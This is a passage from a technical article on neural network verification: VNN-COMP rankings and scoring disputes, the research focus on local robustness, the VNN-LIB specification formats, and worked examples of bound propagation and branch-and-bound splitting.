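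The ranking calls for caution because α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including LSNC-ReLU, alone or with others. The number of tools that agree on an answer also varies. On ACAS Xu, three tools settled every instance and each reported 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, while the 68 proofs on LSNC-ReLU come from two tools.

### False proofs that nobody can refute

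The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN came next with 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its results on other benchmarks give reason for doubt. It proved only 35 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it gave ten incorrect results on other regular benchmarks. Other tools found no counterexamples to ACT's ViT proofs, but they had little chance of catching a false one because the proposers had removed the images that were easy to attack. The proposers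 warn that ViT may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Excluding ACT's results increases α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck from about 65 points to 69, so the doubt does not affect first place.

In 2024, α,β-CROWN's developers discovered that another tool, Marabou, gave unsound results on the ViT benchmark. Brix and colleagues trace the problem to a step in which Marabou passed the query to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi could report that no solution existed on instances where the developers expected a counterexample.

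SoundnessBench addresses this problem by planting counterexamples. Every instance in the 2025 version was false, so the 18 proofs reported by CORA and the 12 reported by NeuralSAT must all be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. The 2026 version mixed true and false instances. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 correctly but lost 150 points for one incorrect result, which put Vibecheck in first place with 53 correct and none wrong. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results.

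The organisers count missing or invalid counterexamples together with false proofs, so their penalty totals do not directly measure soundness. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, received 955 penalties in 2026, and Shriver attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out.

### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

The organisers check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but the result can depend on the machine because different machines can round numbers differently. In 2025 they found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine and narrowly failed to do so on another. They had not seen this in earlier contests, and responded by publishing two rankings. For one, they accepted a counterexample only if it broke the specification with no tolerance when they reran the network on it, while for the other they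 allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

The choice of rule had large effects on some benchmarks. Under the exact rule, NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 credited proofs out of 200 instances. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 instances, so at least 19 instances counted as both proved and refuted. Under the tolerant rule, NNV was penalised for 19 of its proofs, and its score fell from 100 to 0. NNV's developers say that one of its methods for larger networks offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. The exact rule also gave full credit for the 30 impossible proofs on SoundnessBench.

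Across the whole regular track, applying the tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495, of which 437 came from SobolBox, the sampling-based tool. The number rose because the organisers treated more proofs as refuted. Each tool's number of credited counterexamples was the same under both rules. Kaulen and colleagues note in the 2025 contest report that only NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions in the final order.

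Tolerance can also turn a true property into a false one. The absolute-value network from the first section satisfies y ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1. If the checker allows x to fall outside that range by up to a millionth, then x = 1.0000005 counts as a counterexample, because it gives y > 1. A tool that correctly proved the original property would then lose 150 points.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, but allow a small tolerance on its output. The organisers compute that output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. The counterexample earns 10 points if the output breaks the property or comes within 0.0001 of doing so. To refute a proof of the same instance, the output must break the property without that tolerance.

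A proof and a counterexample for the same instance can thus both earn full points. This happened at least once on the cruise-control benchmark in the extended track. The benchmark has 50 instances, but α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. The fixed program also rounds its results, so it makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't guarantee that they are correct for exact real numbers. Such disputes arise only when an output lies extremely close to the boundary of the property, and they don't expose a false proof that no tool has refuted. To catch such proofs, the organisers hope eventually to require tools to support each unsat verdict with evidence that a separate program can check.

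## Why research concentrated on small perturbations

Researchers agree that local robustness dominates the field. Albarghouthi called robustness the most-studied property of neural networks in 2021. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used almost the same words for local robustness in 2026, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the specification in most existing work. The reasons for this focus are harder to establish because researchers usually mention them only in passing.

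### From controllers to photographs

Before verification research turned to images, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a method in 2010 for proving that a network's outputs stay within safe bounds. They replaced the network's smooth activation functions with simpler approximations that a logic solver could handle, and refined the approximations whenever they produced a false alarm. The method worked only on networks with at most about 20 hidden units.

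In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that changes too small to see could alter an accurate image classifier's answer. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this failure also gave researchers a formal specification, since one line of mathematics can state that small changes to an input must cause only small changes to the output. A network cannot learn this rule from data alone, because it covers inputs that no dataset contains.

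Verification researchers moved to images over several years, and the move was well advanced by 2020. In 2017 Katz and colleagues built their work on Reluplex around an aircraft controller, although they also checked its robustness. Huang and colleagues published a paper on verifying image classifiers in the same conference volume. In 2018 Gehr and colleagues introduced AI2, which certified image networks by propagating bounds through them, and several groups began to use such bounds in training. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) lists five benchmarks for the first contest, in 2020. Four used the image collections MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the fifth was ACAS Xu. In 2021 the same two collections supplied seven of the nine benchmarks.

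VNN-COMP began in 2020 and adopted VNN-LIB in 2021, after research had already moved to images, so neither can have caused that move, though both may have prolonged it. Researchers say they focus on robustness because most tasks given to neural networks have no definition and because the networks are easy to fool. The other explanations below are inferences from how people build datasets, algorithms, file formats and contests.

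### Tasks that nobody can define

Some properties make sense for almost any ordinary program, whatever its purpose, such as always finishing or never having its parts wait for each other forever. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) contrasts programs that have such natural specifications with neural networks, for which it may be unclear what correctness means. Robustness provides a specification for neural networks because it is, in Albarghouthi's word, "generic", and applies equally to classifiers of photographs, malware and film reviews.

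Alberti, Bobot and colleagues at the French research institute CEA-List develop CAISAR, a system for writing specifications and passing them to verifiers. In *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), they give the same reason for the emphasis on local robustness: inputs such as images and text consist of so many numbers that a functional specification is often impractical or impossible to write.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a specification would ideally cover the inputs that a network will receive in use, which researchers call the data manifold. For photographs, this would be something like the set of all realistic photographs, which nobody can describe mathematically. Researchers therefore usually use the union of small regions around the training examples instead.

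This explanation is convincing for photographs but much weaker for controllers. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, and its designers could write down what it should do in particular encounters. Properties other than robustness can also be stated without defining the whole task. Albarghouthi's examples include a network that predicts the movement of a pendulum, which should never predict that the pendulum's total energy increases from one step to the next, and a network that describes photographs, which should never report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A.

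Writing such rules requires knowledge of the application. Albarghouthi notes that the ACAS Xu properties needed a domain expert and may still miss unusual cases. Some researchers, including Albarghouthi, consider specification harder than verification. Other properties were available, but robustness was the one that verification researchers could use without a domain expert.

### Thousands of queries from one dataset

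A labelled dataset also makes robustness queries easy to produce. A short program picks an image, reads its label, adds and subtracts ε, and writes the query to a file. The Traffic Signs benchmark in VNN-COMP has 45 such queries, made from three networks, three images for each network and five values of ε.

Automation matters because the files are too long to write by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line to define mathematically but a couple of thousand lines to specify for a network with 792 inputs. The contest also requires automation. According to Brix and colleagues, the organisers encouraged proposers in 2021 to supply a script that could generate new random queries, so that teams could not tune their tools to the exact test. The organisers made random generation compulsory in 2022.

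ACAS Xu shows how much slower the alternative is. Its 186 queries come from only ten properties. Contestants check four of these on all 45 networks, which gives 180 queries, and the other six on one network each. Even this total is only possible because the system has 45 networks with the same inputs and outputs, which is unusual.

The Collins RUL benchmark, on the remaining life of aircraft parts, combines both approaches. According to Ladner and colleagues, its proposers provide a script that picks random points from a test set and builds robustness properties around them, changing between 2 and 16 inputs by 5 to 40 percent. It also builds monotonicity properties, which concern whether a prediction rises or falls when an input rises. The proposers supply several rules about whole input ranges but describe no script for generating them.

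The monotonicity queries also reveal the weakness of this explanation, since a script can generate more than robustness. The proposers of LSNC-ReLU, the drone stability benchmark, generated all 80 of its specifications at random. Each query covers a ring-shaped region

c₁ < V(x) < c₂

where V is a function that the proposers had trained together with the controller to measure how far the drone is from its target state. Once V exists, more rings cost nothing. The expensive part is obtaining V, whereas an image dataset comes with its labels. These examples document how people make queries, but no proposer gives convenience as the reason for choosing robustness.

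### A visible failure and a shared score

Albarghouthi's other reason for the focus on robustness is that deep learning models are "infamous for their fragility". An adversarial example is easy to show to an audience because it consists of two pictures that look the same but receive different labels. Brix and colleagues begin their history of VNN-COMP with this problem. They argue that such small changes to the input can arise by chance or through an attacker, so safety-critical uses need a rigorous analysis of robustness.

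Robustness also let two research communities use each other's work. Machine-learning researchers could train a network to resist small changes, and verification researchers could prove how well it resisted them. Certified accuracy summarised the result in a single number that new training methods could improve. Cordeiro and colleagues note that training against attacks came before verification, but that current training methods often borrow from the corresponding verification methods.

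Training and verification researchers shared less than this suggests. Cordeiro and colleagues draw training and verification as parallel pipelines with only a tentative link between them, and report that the two communities have defined even simple robustness properties differently. The contest ranks verifiers by the queries they settle, not by the shared score. Brix and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most of its networks were trained without regard to later certification, because certified training reduced ordinary accuracy too much.

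Adversarial examples are nevertheless the most likely cause of the move to images, because they appeared before it and researchers cite them as their motive. But adversarial examples do not explain why researchers restricted perturbations to a small L∞ ball. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues were already disputing the assumption that attackers would stay within that limit.

### Small boxes suit the algorithms

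A small box is usually easier to verify than a large one, because fewer neurons can switch between on and off. Researchers who want to report success on a large network therefore have a reason to keep the box small. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that local robustness tools scale to networks with thousands of neurons, while existing verifiers for global robustness handle at most tens.

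Part of this gap arises because a global query has no fixed central input with a known class. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that a tool can recognise a counterexample to local robustness by running the network once, but a counterexample to global robustness is always a pair of inputs.

The comparison between thousands and tens of neurons therefore varies both the size of the input set and the number of inputs that vary. It does not show that verifying a large region is impractical when a query concerns one input at a time. α,β-CROWN's full score on the contest's region benchmarks suggests that such verification is practical for small networks.

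Benchmarks may also have influenced which methods were developed. Developers who expect their tools to be evaluated on image benchmarks will spend their time on methods for small boxes, and those methods will then look naturally suited to the problem. The available evidence is not enough to separate this effect from a real difference in difficulty, and both probably contribute.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could express

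VNN-LIB began as a language for simple queries about one network. For the absolute-value network, the claim that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1 becomes a description of its failure:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

Names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y for its outputs. No name stands for a second network, or for the same network run on a second input. According to Alberti and colleagues, such a file can require that each input and each output lie between two limits, and that one output be no larger than certain others. Contest files can also join several such conditions with "or".

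Alberti and colleagues write that the designers of VNN-LIB built the format around the community's existing focus on local robustness. The format then made other properties harder to state, though contest proposers found several workarounds.

The proposers of LinearizeNN, the aircraft taxiing benchmark, needed to compare a controller's output f(x) with a linear formula in its input. Their property has the form

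A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

where A and b define the linear formula, and L and U set the permitted error. The limits on the output change with the input, which the proposers could not express in VNN-LIB. They therefore added a skip connection to the network, which carries the input values past the other layers and places them beside the output. With both available, one more linear layer can calculate

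z = f(x) − (A·x + b)

and the specification needs only the fixed limits L ≤ z ≤ U. If a controller must stay within 0.1 of 2x + 1, for example, the extended network can output f(x) − 2x − 1, and the verifier checks that this lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

The ml4acopf benchmark was harder to specify because the physical rules of an electricity grid involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not support. Its network therefore includes an added component that calculates how badly each prediction violates the rules on power balance, line capacity, generator output and voltage. The specification only requires that the violation stay below a tolerance. This keeps the specification simple, but the verifier must handle the sines, cosines and squares in the network.

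NN4Sys, which concerns networks inside computer systems, includes a database index that originally used several small networks arranged in a tree. The first network's prediction determined which one ran next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle that switch, so NN4Sys replaced the tree with one larger network trained for the purpose. A proof about the larger network does not directly establish anything about the original tree.

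Boetius and Leue turned the idea of extending the network into a general method. To compare nearby inputs, they place a small hand-built network in front that takes an input x and a shift τ, with every component of τ between −ε and ε. It outputs x and x + τ, moving the second back to the edge of the allowed domain if necessary. Two copies of the network under test process the pair, and another hand-built network calculates

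δ − (largest difference between the two outputs)

where δ is the permitted change. The property holds exactly when this number is never negative. Ordinary network layers can perform the whole calculation, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. An existing verifier then sees one large network with a box of inputs and a condition on one output, provided it can handle a network of this shape.

VNN-LIB 1.0 made it awkward to compare two inputs or two networks. This may partly explain why so few benchmarks compared two inputs, although these workarounds existed. The format cannot explain why so few benchmarks covered a whole region, because it placed no upper limit on the size of the input box. An engineer could always use it for an operating region defined by ranges, as ACAS Xu shows.

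### What changed in VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of version 2.0, asked for comments on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, in July 2025 and announced the release that December. A query now begins by declaring each network, with its inputs and outputs, and can then place conditions on all of them together. Roy and colleagues describe several additions:

- A network can have more than one input or output, such as a photograph together with data about how somebody took it.
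- A query can refer to values in a network's hidden layers.
- Users can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, for example to compare a network before and after retraining.
- Every value has a declared number type, such as 32-bit floating point.

Roy and colleagues object to the old practice of merging networks partly because the proof then covers the merged file, which is not the file the user will deploy.

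They also gave the language a formal grammar and meaning, and checked the definitions for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar or meaning, and different tools accepted incompatible variants of it. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. These accounts may differ because tools read the old format in different ways.

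The new grammar removes the need for some workarounds but not all. It lets a condition combine inputs and outputs, so LinearizeNN's property could be stated directly. It supports addition, subtraction and multiplication but not sines or cosines, so ml4acopf still needs its extra component. The grammar still cannot refer to a dataset, which Cordeiro and colleagues had listed among the old format's main shortcomings.

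The new version of the format spread quickly, but it has not yet changed what the main contest measures. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track were available in both versions, so none depended on the new features. Four benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, which shows that the format's earlier limits had kept some new kinds of benchmark out. All four were in the extended track, where they made up 200 of the 245 queries, so they did not count towards the main ranking.

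### What the contest rewards

Brix and colleagues list shaping future research among the organisers' goals for the contest. They expect a benchmark's visibility to draw attention to the problem it is based on. By the same reasoning, a contest made up largely of image queries will draw attention to images.

The contest's rules could help keep the existing mix of benchmarks in place. Developers vote on the benchmarks, and each has an interest in choosing those that suit their own tool. The six-hour cap on total running time favours queries that tools can settle quickly and leaves no obvious place for a single query that needs a day of computing. When Katz and colleagues first ran the ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. The contest version allows 116 seconds for each of 186 queries, or just under six hours in total.

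Reusing benchmarks saves work, because proposers already have the files and developers have already adapted their tools to them. It also lets organisers measure progress, which Brix and colleagues found hard when benchmarks changed every year. They advised newcomers to begin with fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, because supporting these took relatively little effort and covered many past benchmarks. This advice is sensible for each new team, but it directs more work towards problems that the field already studies.

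Ladner et al. and Brix et al. document the contest's rules, but not why people voted as they did. At least half of the developers voted to promote LSNC-ReLU in 2026, although only α,β-CROWN had settled any of its instances the year before, which counts against explaining the votes by self-interest alone. The contest's time limit does not exclude whole regions, since the small networks in LSNC-ReLU and cersyve need very little of the time available.

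### Critics and defenders

Boetius and Leue object that current methods "almost exclusively" consider small regions around known inputs. They think a network in use will very likely receive inputs unlike any it was trained on, and they want guarantees that cover every possible input. Cordeiro and colleagues also want richer specifications, but they see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs outside the data manifold, which should never occur in normal operation.

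Both sides would want the network to handle a photograph of an unfamiliar dog, which can be realistic even when it is far from every training image. They disagree about inputs such as random noise. One of Boetius and Leue's definitions accommodates these by adding an output class for inputs on which the network is not robust. The disagreement largely disappears for a controller whose whole input range consists of possible physical states.

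Cordeiro and colleagues have a further argument, which concerns the system around the network. Suppose a braking program must stop a car before it hits an obstacle. The program measures distance in metres, but it may divide by 100 before passing the number to a network, so that 20 metres becomes 0.2. A proof of safety then needs three steps:

1. The network meets a condition on its own inputs, such as giving a "brake" output whenever the distance input is below 0.2.
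2. This condition implies the intended behaviour in physical units, which is braking at distances below 20 metres.
3. That behaviour implies that the whole program is safe.

Standard verifiers deal only with the first step. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty in the second step the "embedding gap", and argue that specification languages should let users state the conversion between metres and network inputs explicitly. Local robustness around recorded measurements would not complete the argument, because the program also needs the right output at distances nobody recorded.

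Alberti and colleagues see an "urgent need" for more expressive specification languages. In CAISAR, a user can require two networks to give outputs within 0.125 of each other for every combination of five inputs between 0 and 1. CAISAR automatically edits the networks to encode this requirement and can send the result to any of nine verifiers. Similar edits were made by hand for LinearizeNN. Vehicle, another specification language, can pass proved network properties to Agda, where a user can reason about the larger program. Neither language makes the underlying verification problem easier to solve.

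The case for robustness as a common test is that it makes tools easier to compare. Brix and colleagues describe a field that produced dozens of papers a year, many with both a new method and new benchmarks, so authors could tune their methods to problems they had chosen. Their answer was a contest that ran every tool on the same queries and comparable hardware. Robustness suits this purpose because whoever proposes a benchmark can change the difficulty while keeping the question the same. The VGGNet16 queries, for example, range from changing a single pixel value to changing all 150,528. Brix and colleagues do not argue that robustness matters more than other properties. When the VGGNet16 benchmark was added in 2022, the largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, up from about 856,000 in 2020.

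Success on such a test is useful beyond images if the same tools also do well on other properties. The 2026 rankings suggest that the leading tools do well on region benchmarks in general, but the evidence is less clear for stability. Brix and colleagues recognised in 2023 that the test was narrow, listing verification outside classification among the field's remaining challenges and calling it "underexplored".

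## How verifiers work, and why larger regions cost more

A verifier cannot run a network on every input in a set, so it computes guaranteed limits on what the network can output. The limits are correct for a set of any size, but they get looser as the set grows, and the verifier then has to cut the set into pieces. A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to show why:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

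Its graph looks like a tent. The output is 0 up to x = −0.5, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The property to prove is y ≤ 0.75, which is true for every x.

### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. It calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum from the upper limits of the values with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. It does the reverse for the lower limit.

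Suppose x lies between 0.65 and 0.85. The three ReLUs then receive values between 1.15 and 1.35, between 0.65 and 0.85, and between 0.15 and 0.35. These are all positive, so every neuron is on throughout the set. Researchers call such neurons stable. The formula reduces to (x + 0.5) − 2x + (x − 0.5) = 0, which completes the proof. Even plain interval arithmetic is enough, since it shows that y is at most 1.35 − 2·0.65 + 0.35 = 0.4.

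Now let x range from −1 to 1. The ReLUs receive values from −0.5 to 1.5, from −1 to 1, and from −1.5 to 0.5. All three neurons are unstable (on for some inputs and off for others). Intervals give y an upper limit of 1.5 − 2·0 + 0.5 = 2, four times the true maximum, so the proof fails. As with the absolute-value network, the limit combines neuron values that no single x produces.

The error compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they spread a verifier's work over two graphics processors (GPUs) and had to use intervals for some of the hidden neurons. The output limits moved by up to 5.6 on a contest network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers.

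### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses every unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU receives a value z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin.

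*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN combines these lines. The verifier starts at the output and works back towards the input. To get an upper limit, it replaces a ReLU with its upper line where the weight is positive and with its lower line where the weight is negative. This gives one linear formula in the inputs, and finding its maximum over a box takes one short calculation.

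For x between −1 and 1, the replacements are:

- ReLU(x + 0.5) ≤ 0.75x + 0.75
- −2·ReLU(x) ≤ −2αx
- ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.25x + 0.25

Together they give

y ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)x

With α at 0 or 1, the upper limit is 2, no better than with intervals. With α at 0.5, x cancels out and the limit is 1. The tool searches for good slopes automatically, hence the α in its name. But no slope gives a limit below 1, so the tool still returns "unknown" for y ≤ 0.75.

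A larger input set makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each of them. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu / (u − l). For the middle neuron, this gap is 0.05 when x stays within 0.1 of zero and 0.5 when x ranges from −1 to 1.

### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the query into cases and bounds each one again. Splitting the example at x = 0 settles it:

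- For x from 0 to 1, the first two neurons are on and only the third is unstable. Its upper line is 0.5x, so y ≤ (x + 0.5) − 2x + 0.5x = 0.5 − 0.5x, which is at most 0.5.
- For x from −1 to 0, the last two neurons are off and only the first is unstable. Its upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, so y is again at most 0.5.

Linear relaxation therefore needs two cases. A verifier that used only intervals and kept halving the unresolved pieces would need five.

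Input splitting cuts the range of one input in two, as in this example. Neuron splitting picks an unstable neuron and treats the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. In this network, splitting the middle neuron has the same effect as cutting the input at zero, because that neuron receives x itself. With many inputs, the boundary between on and off usually runs through the box at an angle, so the two methods produce different pieces.

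If a verifier splits all U unstable neurons, it gets at most 2ᵁ cases. The network is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that each neuron a verifier stabilises halves the maximum number of cases, so stabilising ten divides it by 1,024.

A user can also hand the search to a general optimisation program through mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU, with input z and output h, gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, together with four conditions:

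h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·δ, h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

The conditions force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. Solvers for such problems also use branch and bound. They first let δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the same upper line as before, and then try 0 and 1 separately.

### From one input to many

We can extend this to d inputs, each between −1 and 1, by applying the tent function to each one and adding the results. The true maximum of the sum is 0.5d, and the property to prove is that the sum is at most 0.75d.

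Linear relaxation limits each copy to 1 before its input is split and to 0.5 after a split at zero. After splits on k different inputs, the limit on the sum is

0.5k + (d − k) = d − 0.5k

and this is at most 0.75d only if k is at least d/2. If all splits are at zero, every case in the finished proof needs at least d/2 of them. Each split doubles the number of cases below it, so the proof has at least 2^(d/2) cases. For 100 inputs that is about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years at a million cases per second.

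The number of splits also depends on how close the property comes to failing. Proving that the sum is at most 0.9d would take only d/5 splits in each case, while proving the tightest true bound, 0.5d, would take all d.

The growth comes from the method, not from the difficulty of the problem. Because the copies do not interact, a verifier could prove y ≤ 0.75 for each input separately, with 2d cases in total. Ordinary networks mix their inputs in the first layer, which usually rules out this shortcut.

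If every input instead stays between 0.65 and 0.85, all 3d neurons are stable and the proof is immediate, even for thousands of inputs.

### Why small balls do not add up to a region

Every box of radius 0.1 inside the region is easy to verify, because at most one of the three neurons in each copy is unstable and linear relaxation limits the copy to 0.5 without any splitting. But covering the whole region with these boxes would take 10ᵈ of them for d inputs, since each input's range from −1 to 1 needs ten intervals of width 0.2.

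| Inputs (d) | Cases with splits at zero | Boxes of radius 0.1 | Cases if each input is treated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 million | 12 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10²⁰ | 40 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 200 |

Balls around data points do worse than this grid because data points are unevenly spaced, so some balls overlap while other parts of the region stay uncovered. Covering all possible CIFAR-10 images with balls of radius 8/255 would take at least 10³⁶⁹⁴ balls even in a perfect arrangement, the inverse of the volume calculated earlier.

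Balls can cover a whole region if the network has few inputs. If each ball reaches 2 percent of the range in either direction, 25 of them span one input, and about 9.8 million cover the five inputs of ACAS Xu. A sixth input raises that to 244 million. Input splitting also covers a region with boxes, but it adapts their size. It keeps a large box where the limits already prove the property and cuts the box into smaller ones where they do not. Cutting a box leaves no gaps or overlaps between the pieces.

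### Splitting inputs or neurons

For an image network with 3,072 inputs, halving every input's range once would produce about 10⁹²⁵ pieces, while halving only one would barely change the limits. Neuron splitting does not depend on the number of inputs in this way, and a small ε keeps many neurons stable, leaving fewer cases to check. Neuron splitting therefore suits high-dimensional inputs with a small ε, but success is not guaranteed, as the unresolved certified-training queries show.

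With a few inputs over wide ranges, nearly every neuron may be unstable, so the number of possible on-off patterns, 2ᵁ, is enormous. Most of those patterns never occur, however, because all the neurons depend on the same few inputs. The three neurons in the tent network have eight possible patterns, but only four occur as x runs from −1 to 1. For example, any x large enough to turn the third neuron on also turns on the other two. Splitting an input range narrows the limits on all neurons at once, so input splitting works better in this setting.

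Tool developers have reached the same division of labour. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA does both at the same time. For input splitting, α,β-CROWN offers a choice of rules. One cuts the longest side of the box. Another, which Li and colleagues say they often prefer, cuts the input i with the largest value of

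|aᵢ|·(uᵢ − lᵢ)

where aᵢ is the weight of that input in the linear formula for the limit, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of its range. A wide range matters little if the output hardly depends on it. Each piece needs only a short calculation, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

This helps to explain why α,β-CROWN did better on the contest's region benchmarks than on its image benchmarks.

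### What NP-completeness means here

To prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues turned a logic problem called 3-SAT into a verification query. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". One way to do the conversion is to give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, the neuron

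ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the values break the clause (a and b false, c true) and 0 otherwise. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so it can rule out fractional values. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a solution to the puzzle, and a verifier that can decide whether such an input exists has solved it. The contest's SAT ReLU benchmark rests on the same idea. Ladner and colleagues give its size as c + 2v hidden neurons for a puzzle with c clauses and v variables.

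A polynomial-time method for all ReLU queries would therefore provide one for every problem in NP. No one knows whether such a method exists, because the P versus NP question is still open, so NP-completeness does not prove that verification must take exponential time. NP-completeness also describes the hardest possible networks, and a trained controller may be much easier to verify.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish small regions from large ones. If you shrink the input box of a hard query by a factor of 1,000 and multiply the first layer's weights by 1,000, the query stays exactly as hard. A box is effectively "small" when few of the network's neurons change state within it. For a fixed network, enlarging the box can increase the number of these neurons but can't reduce it.

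### Choosing better splits

Much recent progress has come from reducing the number of cases. In the tent network, cutting at x = −0.5, where the first neuron changes state, also proves y ≤ 0.75, because the upper bounds on y are 0 on the left and about 0.67 on the right. These bounds are too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6, but a cut at zero would still prove it.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out several candidate splits before committing to one. In the verifier Marabou, they count how many other neurons become stable in each of the two branches, a and b, and score the split as

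a·b / (a + b + 1)

A split scores higher when it helps both branches. In the tent network, a cut at zero stabilises one other neuron on each side and scores 1/3. A cut at −0.5 stabilises two on the left and none on the right, so it scores 0. The full method looks two splits ahead, which is slow, so the team uses it only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects every later case.

The gains varied widely. On NAP, a benchmark whose specifications define broad input regions by which neurons are active, Marabou solved 47 of 235 queries instead of 30. On four handwritten-digit networks, the change ranged from one fewer query solved to nine more, out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, which already looked one split ahead, the method solved only two more queries across six image networks, but it sped up proofs that needed splitting by 15 to 24 percent on average.

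These results suggest that the choice of split matters more for broad regions than for small balls. The evidence is limited because NAP is a single benchmark and other settings of the same method solved as few as 36 of its queries. Looking ahead also takes extra computation, which slowed one easy NAP query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, although it cut the time for a hard query about a database index from 538 seconds to 66.

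### Discarding what is already proved

A proof attempt that fails on the whole box often succeeds on part of it. With α = 0, the linear limit on the tent network is y ≤ 1 + x, which proves y ≤ 0.75 for every x up to −0.25. The verifier can discard that part and try again on the interval from −0.25 to 1. There the first neuron is stable and the third has a tighter upper line, so the new limit on y is 0.6, which completes the proof without any splitting.

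Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, applies this idea to every piece in the search. Relaxed clipping, the version that needs less computation, shrinks the box to fit the part that is still unproved. Complete clipping also uses the linear condition directly to tighten the limits on hidden neurons. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results on three benchmarks solved by input splitting. The first concerns Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system settles at its target.

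| Benchmark | Pieces, no clipping | Pieces, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping cut the number of pieces on the Lyapunov benchmark by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent, because each remaining piece took longer to process. On NN4Sys it halved the number of pieces but made the tool slower. The number of pieces is therefore a poor guide to running time when the methods differ. The paper's notation suggests that the times without clipping come from the 2024 contest, so differences in hardware may also have affected the time comparisons.

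The benefit was clearer on two harder problems, stability tasks for a simulated drone that cover large ranges of physical states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN reached the three-day limit on both. With relaxed clipping, it finished the smaller task in 58 hours, after 2.6 billion pieces. Complete clipping needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion pieces for the same task, and it was the only version to finish the larger one, in 29 hours. Neither task would fit within the contest's six-hour limit.

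Clipping does not remove the underlying growth. In the sum of d tent functions, the same linear limit proves the property on part of the box, but with two or more inputs, the smallest box containing the unproven part is still the original box. Relaxed clipping therefore cannot shrink the box until the verifier has made some splits.

### Mixed-integer programming on small control networks

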